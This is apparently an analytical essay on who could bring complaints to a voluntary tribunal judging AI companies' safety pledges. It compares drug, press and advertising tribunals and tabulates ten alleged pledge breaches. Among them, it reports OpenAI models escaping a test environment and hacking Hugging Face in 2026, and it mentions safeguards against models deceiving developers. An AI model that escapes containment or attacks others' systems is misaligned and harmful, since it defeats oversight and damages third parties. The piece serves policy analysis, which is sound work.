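# Who may complain to a voluntary industry tribunal, and which rules would expose broken AI safety pledges

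## What standing means and what an AI safety tribunal would judge

Some industries set up or fund tribunals to rule on complaints against their own members, under a code that those companies have accepted voluntarily. British and Swedish drug makers have policed their advertising this way for decades, American advertisers founded a tribunal in 1971, and most British newspapers and magazines belong to one. AI companies have made public promises about how they will test, secure and release their models, and a similar tribunal could judge whether they keep those promises. Whoever drafts its rules must decide who has standing, the legal term for the right to bring a complaint that the tribunal may consider.

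Most of the experience on this question comes from four existing tribunals. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on complaints that drug companies have broken the code of their UK trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), chiefly in how they promote prescription medicines. Sweden's counterpart was for many years the Information Examiner (IGM, from the Swedish), a physician who heard complaints and searched companies' advertising for breaches (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, 2015). A committee, the IGN, now has that role, according to Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026*.

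In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviews whether national advertising is true and accurate. The advertising industry founded it in response to calls for government regulation, and the non-profit BBB National Programs runs it. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) rules on whether British newspapers and magazines have broken the Editors' Code. It covers more than 1,500 print titles, according to *Complaining to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO)*, a guide from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

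### From filing to ruling

Suppose a hospital pharmacist thinks a drug company's leaflet overstates what its medicine does. She fills in a form on the PMCPA's website and becomes the complainant, with the company as respondent. She need not give her name. The PMCPA will ask whether she has an interest in the matter, such as a job at the company or a competitor, and will tell the respondent about any interest but not her name.

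A senior member of staff, the case preparation manager, then screens the complaint. Under the PMCPA's *5 Actions on Complaints*, the procedural chapter of its rules, the manager can stop a complaint that does not show that a company may have broken the code, or that gives the company too little detail to answer. The pharmacist can ask an independent referee to review that refusal. If the complaint proceeds, the company has fifteen working days to reply in writing. The manager reads the reply and decides whether there is a prima facie case. The PMCPA's *Constitution and Procedure* explains that this means only that there is enough evidence to justify a closer look. Even if the manager finds no such case, the pharmacist can insist on a ruling.

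A panel of at least two people, which may not include the case preparation manager, rules on the complaint. It decides by majority whether the pharmacist has proved her complaint on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. Either side can appeal to a board on which independent members must outnumber industry executives. A company that loses must promise to stop the activity and must pay a charge, and the PMCPA publishes a report of the case. The appeal board can also require an audit, publicly reprimand the company, or report it to the ABPI, which can expel it.

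Most complaints end well before that. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, 262 complaints arrived that year. Seventy had nothing to do with a drug company, the case preparation manager stopped another 73 on first reading, and 19 more ended after the company had replied, which left 100. Of the complaints received in 2024, for which outcomes are complete, 119 went ahead and 69 of those led to at least one finding of breach.

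### Where the authority comes from

When a complaint concerns a company outside the scheme, the PMCPA can only invite the company to accept the code and the tribunal's jurisdiction. If the company declines, the PMCPA cannot pursue the complaint, and the complainant has to try the government's medicines regulator instead.

Tribunals that rely on consent differ in how much power they have to enforce it. Chambers reports that Swedish drug companies have bound themselves by contract to comply with the decisions of their industry's two disciplinary bodies, and that courts there typically treat those decisions as a standard of fair marketing. IPSO's membership contract goes further, because IPSO's *Regulations* (2024) let it fine publishers and go to court to make them hand over documents. The NAD has no such powers, and advertisers may refuse to take part. If one refuses, the NAD refers the matter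 to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission, and issues a press release about the refusal. BBB National Programs puts voluntary compliance with decisions at more than 90%. That is its own figure, but the threat of referral gives advertisers an obvious reason to comply.

An AI tribunal could easily get consent by contract if companies were willing to sign. It is less clear whether a regulator would back it, because a company can break a voluntary promise without breaking any law, and then there may be no agency to refer the case to. The membership contract therefore matters more for AI than for advertising.

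The other obvious worry is that the industry pays for the tribunal that judges it. The ABPI's board appoints the PMCPA, and the usual safeguard is to separate the tribunal's decisions from the trade association. Under the PMCPA's *1 Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority*, the chief executive does not report to the trade association's president on complaint decisions, and staff who once worked for a drug company do not handle cases about that company for at least three years. At IPSO, five of the twelve members of the complaints committee come from the industry.

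### What standing does not settle

Standing is easily confused with other rules that also decide whether a complaint succeeds. Screening is the first decision on whether a complaint goes forward to a ruling. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The tribunal's power to obtain documents matters a great deal when the complainant has few of her own.

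Anyone may complain to the PMCPA anonymously, but having standing does not guarantee that a complaint will go ahead. In 2025 the PMCPA received 58 complaints about drug companies from people it could not contact, and 19 of those complaints, about a third, went ahead. The share was about 60% for people it could contact. Many of the complaints that failed screening contained too little information, and the PMCPA cannot ask an unreachable person for more.

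The PMCPA can request material from a company, and both sides must assist it, but its *Responding to a complaint* says that it is "not an investigatory body" and judges on what the parties send in. IPSO can compel documents only in a standards investigation, which it mainly reserves for serious and systemic failures. An ordinary reader's complaint does not trigger one. When a tribunal cannot investigate for itself, the evidence it sees depends largely on who may complain.

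IPSO also has the narrowest standing rule of the four. It may consider a complaint from someone "personally and directly affected" by the alleged breach. A group representing affected people may complain if the breach is significant and there is a substantial public interest in hearing the complaint. Anyone else may complain only to correct a significant inaccuracy. Natalie Johnson, an IPSO standards officer, explains in *Understanding third-party complaints* that a stranger to the story cannot say how the coverage affected the person in it, or whether a private apology would put things right. That reasoning makes sense for intrusion into grief, but the rule would suit AI safety poorly because a skipped safety test may have harmed no one yet, so nobody could claim to be directly affected.

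### Five ways a case can start

Rival companies, members of the public and campaign groups can complain. The NAD and the PMCPA allow complaints from rivals, but IPSO forbids its members to complain about each other. The tribunal can also open a case without an outside complainant (an own-initiative case), often after monitoring, which is its routine checking of companies' material or conduct. BBB National Programs estimates that the NAD starts 20–25% of its cases this way. An insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor of the respondent, can come forward. The respondent can also report itself, which the PMCPA encourages and then handles like any other complaint.

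Of the 100 complaints that went ahead at the PMCPA in 2025, 61 came from health professionals, although the PMCPA had verified only 15 of them. People describing themselves as members of the public brought 12, rivals brought nine, companies reported themselves in four and insiders brought two. Doctors and pharmacists count as outsiders here, but they can tell when a claim about a drug is wrong. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably an independent researcher who reads what companies publish about their models.

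### What AI companies have promised

A safety pledge is a public promise, not required by law, that an AI company makes about testing, securing or withholding its models, or about publishing information on them. Promises of money, staff or computing power for safety work also count.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in France. The year before, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems for security risks before releasing them, with outside experts involved. They also promised to limit access to the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained system, to people whose jobs required it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it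 had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

A tribunal could compare any of these promises with the company's conduct, but the hard part is finding out what the company did.

| Promise | What a breach could look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | The date passes and no document appears | Anyone |
| Test a model before release | The published test results leave out a risk that the company said it would test for | A specialist reader |
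| Give computing power to safety research | The research team never receives its share | Only staff |
| Restrict access to model weights | People with no need for the weights can copy them | Only staff |

The testing promise is the hardest to classify because outsiders can detect only some breaches. Companies usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A specialist can compare the card with the company's safety framework and notice a gap, but can't tell from it whether the company ran a test after release and described it as if it had come before. Outsiders can also check only some safeguards. If a company promises that its chatbot will refuse to help with chemical weapons, a competent outsider can test this, but nobody outside can inspect the list of employees with access to the model's weights. The wording of the resource promise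 creates a further problem, because a company that has spent little after one year can say that it has three years left.

Disclosure can change who is able to check a promise. If OpenAI had also promised to publish how much computing power the research received each quarter, a specialist could have checked the figures.

Existing tribunals mostly judge conduct that outsiders can see. Zetterqvist and colleagues counted 1,950 findings of breach of specific clauses in the UK drug code between 2004 and 2012. Just over half concerned information, claims and comparisons, which readers can check on the page. The conduct of sales representatives accounted for 4.9%, and gifts, services and hospitality for 3.7%. This may be partly because companies advertise more often than they break the hospitality rules, but the same pattern would appear if people mostly complained about what they can see. Zetterqvist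 and colleagues name undetected violations as their main limitation. For an AI tribunal, experience with misleading advertisements is therefore a fairly good guide to missed publication dates, but a rather poor one to promises kept or broken inside the company.

### Three conditions for a complaint

A rule on standing decides who is eligible to file a complaint. Someone eligible must also know of the breach, have enough evidence of it, and have a reason to file, but the rule does not directly affect these conditions.

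The PMCPA gives lack of evidence as one of the most common reasons for stopping a complaint on first reading. Whether people have reason to file can depend on rules that look minor. The NAD takes complaints "from any source", but under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) it always tells the advertiser who complained, so an employee may file but has a strong reason not to. Rules can also encourage filing. Under the PMCPA rules that Zetterqvist and colleagues examined, a company that reported itself and then lost paid half the usual charge.

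The conditions also have to be met in the same complaint, and with AI pledges they may well not be. A company might promise its safety researchers a fifth of its computing power and quietly give them a twentieth. A rival would gladly complain but wouldn't know about the shortfall. A campaign group might suspect it from the researchers' thin output but would have no figures to show a tribunal. The researchers know exactly what they received and probably have the emails to prove it, but they also have the most to lose by filing. Opening the tribunal to every member of the public would not lead to a complaint in this case. Letting staff file without the company learning their names might, and so might letting the tribunal demand the company's computing records once someone had raised a credible suspicion.

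## Finding out who has exposed broken AI safety pledges

Staff exposed a very similar case in May 2024. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the research of its Superalignment team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team had never received anything close to that. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

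Outsiders working from public documents were the first source in six of ten cases of alleged broken AI safety pledges from 2022 to 2026, and insiders were the first source in three. The outsiders mostly found late, thin or missing reports. When the alleged breach happened inside a company, staff usually revealed it.

### Incidents, changed pledges and broken pledges

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that two of OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment that July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This was a harmful incident, but a tribunal that judges promises could act on it only if OpenAI had made a relevant promise.

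In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. A complainant would have to show that one of the models had reached that level and that OpenAI had continued developing it. The hack is evidence of what the models could do, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI continued developing them afterward.

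A company can also change a pledge. On 16 April 2025, about three weeks after releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, Google published a short safety report on it, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per family of models, after the series became generally available. Under that schedule, Google did not yet owe a detailed report, but it had published the schedule after the model's release. A company breaks a pledge when its conduct falls short of the wording in force at the time, and a tribunal that accepted later wording would let respondents excuse themselves after the fact.

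### Ten cases

The table lists ten cases in which someone accused a company of breaking a specific pledge. The first source is whoever first made the conduct or event public. "Documented" means public records establish what the company did, although the company may still deny breaking a promise.

| Case | Pledge | Alleged conduct | First source | Evidence | Company's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
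| Bing test in India, 2022 | A joint Microsoft–OpenAI board reviews models before release | Microsoft tried out an early GPT-4 without the board's review | Insider, openly | What colleagues had told him | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Admitted |
| Superalignment team, 2023–24 | 20% of OpenAI's computing power over four years | The team got far less | Insiders, through the press | Knowledge of the team's allocation and refused requests | None | Unanswered |
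| GPT-4o, 2024 | Test models for dangers before release | OpenAI rushed the tests | Insiders, through the press | Knowledge of the testing | It cut no corners, but time was tight | Disputed |
| Deep Research, 2025 | Publish a safety report on major releases | OpenAI's report came weeks after release | Outside readers | No report at release | Gave a journalist some test details | Documented |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025 | Publish a safety report on major releases | Google's report came three weeks after release | Outside readers | No report at release | It was keeping its promises | Documented, breach disputed |
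| Gemini 2.5 Pro testers, 2025 | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks | Google would not say whether governments had tested the model | Outside readers | Google's failure to answer | Later named a British government tester | Disputed |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Publish a safety report on major releases | Meta's report was short and lacked detail | Outside readers | The report itself | None reported | Documented, breach unclear |
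| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Publish a safety report on major releases | OpenAI published no report | Outside readers | No report | The model was not at the frontier | Documented, breach disputed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Guard high-risk models against misbehaviour | OpenAI left out the safeguards | Outside readers | OpenAI's published framework | The framework did not require them here | Disputed |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Halt development at "critical" risk | Models arguably passed that level before OpenAI had the safeguards | Victim | The attack | A review was under way | Unsettled |

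### What staff revealed

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early GPT-4, and the board had not reviewed it.

An outsider found the first sign of Microsoft's chatbot trial. In February 2023, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping company Nomic, noticed a complaint that a user had apparently filed on Microsoft's website the previous November, according to Fortune (2023). He inferred that Microsoft had already tried its chatbot in India and Indonesia, but he could not learn from the complaint whether a safety board had approved the trial.

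That part came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who spoke under his own name to the New York Times in June 2024 (Roose, 2024). His evidence was second-hand: colleagues had told him that the board had not given its approval. Microsoft said that it had not used any OpenAI model in the Indian tests. The article as first published, which the NZ Herald reprinted, included only that denial, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated the claim as a disappointment. Microsoft then looked again and confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version of the model, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

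If a tribunal had ruled before Microsoft changed its account, it would have had to weigh hearsay against a flat denial, and Kokotajlo would probably have lost even though he was right.

Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, described the same episode in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed safety processes that people reliably followed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

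This may not have been a public pledge at the time. Microsoft has publicly described the board's reviews and dates its procedures to 2021, but it wrote that description after the test in India. In 2022 the review may have been an internal rule unknown to outsiders. If so, a tribunal for public promises could not have taken the case, even though it is the only one of the ten in which a company has admitted the central accusation.

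The story of OpenAI's computing power also emerged gradually. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he did not mention the promised 20%. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* credits TechCrunch with reporting that OpenAI had not kept that promise, so Kahn may not have been the first to report it.

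Kahn's sources explained how the shortfall arose. OpenAI reassessed its allocation of computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

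OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, so it could no longer convincingly claim that it had years left to keep the promise. It could still have argued that it promised the computing power to the research, not to that particular team. Six people's matching accounts are fairly strong evidence, but Kahn's article doesn't include a figure for how much computing power the team received, and a tribunal would want one.

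In the GPT-4o case, the two sides agreed on most of the facts. The Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report in which three anonymous people said that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date in May 2024. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He said that a week was long enough, and that OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but promised more time for testing in future.

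OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models, and it did test this one. It had not promised to test for any particular length of time, so it would probably have won. The complainants might have done better with a pledge that set a minimum testing period.

A similar accusation came up in 2025, when eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving its testers only a few days, according to Storyboard18. The table does not include this accusation because OpenAI was still about to launch the model, o3, so nobody could yet say that it had released the model without the promised tests.

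### What outsiders found in public documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and within days the newsletter Transformer used public evidence to accuse it of breaking its promises. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the industry's current best. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks when it announced the model, but it had not published a safety report.

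Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found similar promises in a code of conduct from the G7 group of countries and in the commitments that companies made in Seoul. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page report two weeks later and a longer one in late June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that by August, 60 British lawmakers had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

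The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model, and to commit to a timetable for its reports. Their case had a weakness on this point, because the parts of the promise that Google's critics quoted set no deadline. A three-week delay was therefore a breach only if Google owed the report on the day of release. That is the natural reading, because a safety report is most useful when people start using the model, but Google could dispute it.

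Nolan and Kahn also complained about who had tested the model. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing the risks of its models. Google did not answer when the reporters asked whether the British or American government had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Months later, in August, it said that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that had checked the model. A tribunal with the power to demand an answer could have settled the point in a few days.

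Transformer could show that the safety report was missing, but not whether Google had skipped any tests.

Outsiders made similar complaints about three other models. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product, although it gave Transformer some information about its testing on request. Meta published a report on Llama 4, but researchers criticised it as too short and lacking in detail. A complaint about Meta would be harder to win, because a tribunal would have to decide how much detail a company must provide.

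OpenAI openly said that it would not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1. Its reason was that other OpenAI models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many tests, so it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI was not reporting its own breach, because it denied that it owed a report. Its argument was good under the White House promise, which applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best. A complainant would have had a better chance under the G7 code, because its reporting promise refers to "advanced AI systems" in general.

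In this case outsiders could test the model as well as notice that the report was missing. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weak points, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. Such a result would help persuade a tribunal that the missing report mattered, though it would not show what OpenAI tested before release.

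Only one of the outsiders' six accusations concerned safeguards inside a company. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, one step below "critical". If OpenAI uses a model at that level heavily for its own research, its framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or working against their intentions. In February 2026 safety experts, including the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

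OpenAI answered that it owed the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to operate alone for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The dispute was therefore about how to read the framework and how independently the model could work. Outsiders could argue about the wording as well as anyone, but OpenAI knew far more about the model.

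### An attack that raised the question of a pledge

Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It said so publicly that week, and watchdogs then connected the attack with OpenAI's pledge to halt development. Hugging Face could report a break-in, but it needed OpenAI to explain how the models had escaped from their test environment.

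Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson, the founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading of the definition, OpenAI's models were critical, since they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He said OpenAI's best defence was that the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were critical, but promised to publish a technical report after its review.

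The attack also weakened the defence OpenAI had used in February. Johnson argued that these models, unlike GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's account, could clearly operate alone for long periods, so OpenAI now owed the safeguards it had said were unnecessary. This accusation concerns only the newer models and does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Counting the first sources

The answer to who exposes broken pledges depends heavily on what the company had promised.

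| First source | Promises to publish or explain | Promises about conduct inside the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers of public documents | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Insiders, through the press | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Insiders, openly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Victims | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rivals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Insiders were the first source in three of the five cases about conduct inside companies, but they did not reveal most of the breaches across all ten cases. Five cases are too few to support a percentage.

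The general claim would still fail if the cases were counted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice because different people raised the two complaints. If it counted once and the o3 accusation were added, outsiders would still lead by five cases to four. The list also leaves out xAI's missed deadline for a safety framework, which anyone could have noticed and which would add a case for outside readers. It also omits Anthropic's own reports that it had not fully complied with its safety policy, which would add at least one self-report.

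The Indian test would be harder to classify if the first trace counted, because Schmidt spotted it 16 months before Kokotajlo spoke. Campaign groups also combine different kinds of evidence. Two non-profit watchdogs drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts for "The OpenAI Files", according to Fortune (2025). A tribunal that recorded only who filed the complaint would count such a dossier as an outsider's work, even if insiders had supplied the decisive facts.

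Complaints from outsiders and insiders also tend to raise different problems for a tribunal. Nobody disputes that Google's report came three weeks after the release or that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, so the tribunal would mainly have to interpret the promise. In the Indian case, it would first have had to find out what Microsoft had done.

Insiders' evidence also took longer to come out. Outsiders accused Google within days of the Gemini release, but the public learned about the missing review in India more than a year after the test, long after Microsoft had launched the product worldwide. The claims about the Superalignment team's computing power came out only after the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. By then, a ruling could have embarrassed the company but could not have given the team its computing power.

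### Breaches that nobody revealed

Any list of known breaches leaves out those that nobody revealed. The number of cases in each row depends on how often companies break that kind of promise and how likely someone is to notice a breach and reveal it.

For promises about internal conduct, that likelihood is unknown and may be low. If staff revealed one in five of the breaches that only they can see, a purely illustrative rate, the three insider cases would imply a total of fifteen. Twelve would still be secret, and there would be more secret breaches than known ones.

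The known cases suggest that discovery often depends on luck. Kokotajlo spoke after refusing to sign an exit agreement, at the risk of losing shares worth about $1.7 million. Microsoft at first denied what he said, and later said it had learned the truth only after "more research", so even the company's official account was unreliable. Microsoft could hardly have reported a breach to a tribunal if the people responsible for such reports didn't know about it.

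All three insider cases concern OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. OpenAI may break more promises than its competitors, but it had also lost at least eight safety researchers in the months before Kahn's article, including the two who led the Superalignment team, and former employees can speak more freely than current ones. Transformer quoted a Wired article saying that reviewers at Google had quit over the handling of their concerns about product launches, but the passage did not link those concerns to a particular pledge. The lack of insider cases at Google and Meta does not show that these companies keep all their internal promises.

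The table also lists no breach of a promise to restrict access to model weights. Companies may have kept that promise, or people who saw a breach may have said nothing.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because accusing a company of publishing a late or thin report is easy, and some of these accusations might fail before a tribunal. The number of such cases also depends on how much companies have promised to publish. If they stopped promising safety reports, outsiders would find fewer breaches, even though the companies would be acting no more safely.

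The count of zero for rivals is especially hard to interpret. AI companies compete closely and hire one another's staff, so they may well hear about breaches that the public does not. But a rival that knew of a breach had no tribunal to complain to. It would have had to accuse its competitor in public while its own record was open to the same attack.

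## Letting rival companies complain

American advertisers can complain about each other to the NAD, and often do. Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases the NAD closed in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 143 cases include 24 checks on whether advertisers had complied with earlier decisions. Without those, competitors brought 83 of 119 cases, or 70%.

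Drug companies now bring fewer complaints about each other to the PMCPA. Zetterqvist and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2012 they brought 243 of its 933 complaints (26%), and 28% of those in Sweden. In 2025 rivals brought only nine of the 100 complaints that went ahead at the PMCPA, after five in 2024 and two in 2023. The older count includes complaints that failed screening, so the percentages are not quite comparable, but the number rivals filed also fell, from about 27 a year to ten in 2025. The PMCPA does not explain the fall.

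### Settling before filing

A drug company must raise a complaint about a competitor with that competitor before going to the PMCPA. Under the PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue* guidance, the complainant normally telephones first and then sets out in writing which clauses of the code it thinks the material breaks. The competitor normally has ten working days to reply, or fewer if public health is at stake, and can agree to change the material without admitting a breach. The complainant then has about ten working days to say which points remain open, and the talks can continue as long as they make progress.

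If the talks fail, or the other company refuses to hold them, the complainant may file. Its chief executive must sign or authorise the complaint, which may cover only what the companies discussed. A company that argued about clause 6.1 in the talks, for example, cannot complain about the same matter under clause 14.4. Respondents often claim that the complainant has not followed these rules, and the case preparation manager must decide whether it has.

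The PMCPA lets a company skip the talks only if it alleges that a competitor has broken a promise made to the PMCPA after an earlier ruling. The Swedish rules that Zetterqvist and colleagues examined went further and let a company skip the talks when the conduct seriously disregarded good industry practice or when quick action could prevent further damage.

Australia's drug industry also requires talks between the two companies. *The Standards for Intercompany Dialogue* (2024), from Medicines Australia, asks both to aim for a timely agreement. The NAD's published filing steps include no such talks. Under Medicines Australia's *Complaints Process for Industry* (2025), the complaining company's managing director must sign the complaint or delegate that authority in writing to a senior executive.

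Requiring talks and signatures probably weeds out weak complaints. Nine of the ten complaints that drug companies filed about each other in 2025 went ahead, compared with half of all other complaints about drug companies.

The drawback is that a successful settlement leaves no public ruling. The PMCPA's *Intercompany complaints* says that if a company breaks a promise it made in the talks, its rival can take the original dispute to the PMCPA, but the code does not cover the promise itself.

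Private settlements would be a bigger problem for AI safety pledges. A drug company ends most of the harm when it withdraws a misleading leaflet. But two AI companies could settle a dispute over a skipped safety test without the model's users ever learning about it. A tribunal could still encourage talks, but it should require the companies to send it any settlement for publication.

The tribunal would also need something like the Swedish exception for urgent cases, because two rounds of ten working days take four weeks and OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week.

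### What a complaint costs

BBB National Programs sets the NAD's filing fee according to the complainant's annual revenue and the complexity of the case, with a discount for National Partners. The table shows the fees from January 2026, and the lower figure in each cell is for partners.

| Type of case | Revenue under $250 million | Revenue from $250 million to $5 billion | Revenue over $5 billion |
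|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $8,400–$10,500 | $31,080–$38,850 | $40,320–$50,400 |
| Fast track, for a single simple issue | $12,600–$15,750 | $35,280–$44,100 | $44,520–$55,650 |
| Complex | $25,200–$31,500 | $44,520–$55,650 | $66,360–$82,950 |

A fast-track complaint that concerns only whether an advertisement discloses enough costs a flat $11,760 or $14,700. The NAD can waive all or part of a fee for a complainant in financial hardship.

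At the PMCPA, a company pays only if it loses. The PMCPA's *Administrative charges* sets the basic charge at £5,000 for members of the trade association and £6,000 for other companies. A company that complains pays this if the panel rejects its allegation and it accepts the decision, or if the panel upholds the allegation but the appeal board overturns the ruling. A company that appeals against the panel's decision and loses pays £13,000 or £14,000. Complainants from outside the industry pay nothing.

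These charges apply to each "matter", the PMCPA's term for a separate allegation, and the average case from 2024 involved nearly six. If a member company makes six allegations, the panel upholds two, and both sides accept the result, the complainant owes £20,000 and the company that broke the code owes £10,000. The PMCPA therefore advises companies to cite as few clauses as possible, since one breach is enough to stop a claim.

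The PMCPA (2026) consulted in August and September on new procedures for early 2027 and did not propose changing this rule or the requirement to hold talks. It plans to reject most complaints about conduct more than two years old, but a company that starts talks within the two years will keep its right to complain even if the talks run past that limit.

A charge for losing would work less well for AI pledges than a flat fee, because it would most discourage complaints that the complainant cannot be sure of proving. Those are mainly about conduct inside companies.

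### What rivals complain about

Rivals complain when a competitor's conduct takes sales from them. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, which make the best-known weight-loss drugs, brought nine of the NAD cases that closed in 2025 against pharmacies, clinics and other sellers of compounded versions, which pharmacies mix. In eight, the advertiser agreed to change or drop claims, or the NAD recommended that it do so. The NAD referred the ninth to the government.

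Comparative advertising gives rivals an even more direct reason to complain. The NAD classed 20 of the 2025 cases as disputes over comparative performance, and competitors brought 19 of them. Competitors brought only five of the ten cases about endorsements, and the NAD opened the other five itself. An influencer who hides a payment misleads the public but may not take sales from any particular competitor.

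Rivals are also good at judging this kind of evidence. An air purifier company can buy a competitor's machine and test it in its own laboratory. Excluding follow-up checks, the NAD decided the claims in 65 of the competitors' cases without referring them to the government, and in 60 of those the challenged claims failed at least partly. Companies choose which cases to bring, though, so this doesn't show that most of their suspicions are right.

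An AI company would have similar advantages in judging a competitor's system cards and released models, but it usually couldn't see what happened inside the competitor. An employee hired from the competitor might know, but a complaint based on that knowledge could expose the employee to a claim for breach of confidence.

Rivals would therefore mostly bring the same kinds of cases as outside readers, but with more money and technical skill behind them.

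### When a complaint is worth the cost

A company has a financial reason to complain if G > F + C + qL, where G is its expected gain, F is the fee, C is the cost of preparing the case, q is the chance of a counter-complaint, and L is what a counter-complaint would cost the company.

Suppose two companies each have over $5 billion in revenue and pay the NAD's highest fee. All other figures in this example are invented. A competitor's false claim costs a drug maker $20 million a year in profit. The drug maker thinks a ruling would win back half a year's loss, and it has a 60% chance of winning, so its expected gain is $6 million.

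The other is an AI company that learns a competitor has skipped a promised safety test. The company expects a win to bring it $2 million from customers who care about safety. It has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is $1 million.

| | Drug maker | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $6,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fee | $82,950 | $82,950 |
| Preparing the case | $500,000 | $500,000 |
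| Counter-complaint: chance × cost | 30% × $3,000,000 = $900,000 | 50% × $5,000,000 = $2,500,000 |
| Gain minus costs | $4,517,050 | −$2,082,950 |

The drug maker files a complaint and the AI company does not. The fee hardly affects either decision, since a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in the same amount in less than nine minutes. The AI company would file only if the chance of a counter-complaint were below about 8%. Abolishing the fee would raise that threshold only to 10%.

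The AI company gains little from a ruling because others share the benefit. Customers who leave the competitor may go to a third company, and the public gets most of the benefit of a safer model. The gain could be much larger if the competitor skipped the test to launch first, but then only a quick ruling would help. The NAD aims to decide fast-track cases within 20 business days, while PMCPA cases from 2024 took about a year on average.

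AI companies have much to lose from a counter-complaint because they have made similar promises and have often been accused of breaking them. OpenAI would have taken a risk by complaining about Google's three-week delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. OpenAI's own report on Deep Research had come weeks late, and it was about to release GPT-4.1 without one. Even without a counter-complaint, a ruling that companies must publish reports on the day of release would have bound OpenAI as well.

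A company with a clean record has less reason to fear a counter-complaint. If the AI company in the example thought the chance of one was only 5%, it would expect a net gain of about $167,000 from filing.

Counter-complaints occur, but they don't stop companies from using the NAD. At least five pairs of companies had complaints against each other in the 2025 cases. Verizon exchanged complaints with both AT&T and T-Mobile. BBB National Programs does not describe any of these as retaliation, and competitors that advertise heavily would sometimes challenge each other anyway. Phone companies can win customers back by stopping a rival's misleading offer, so they may find complaining worth the trouble.

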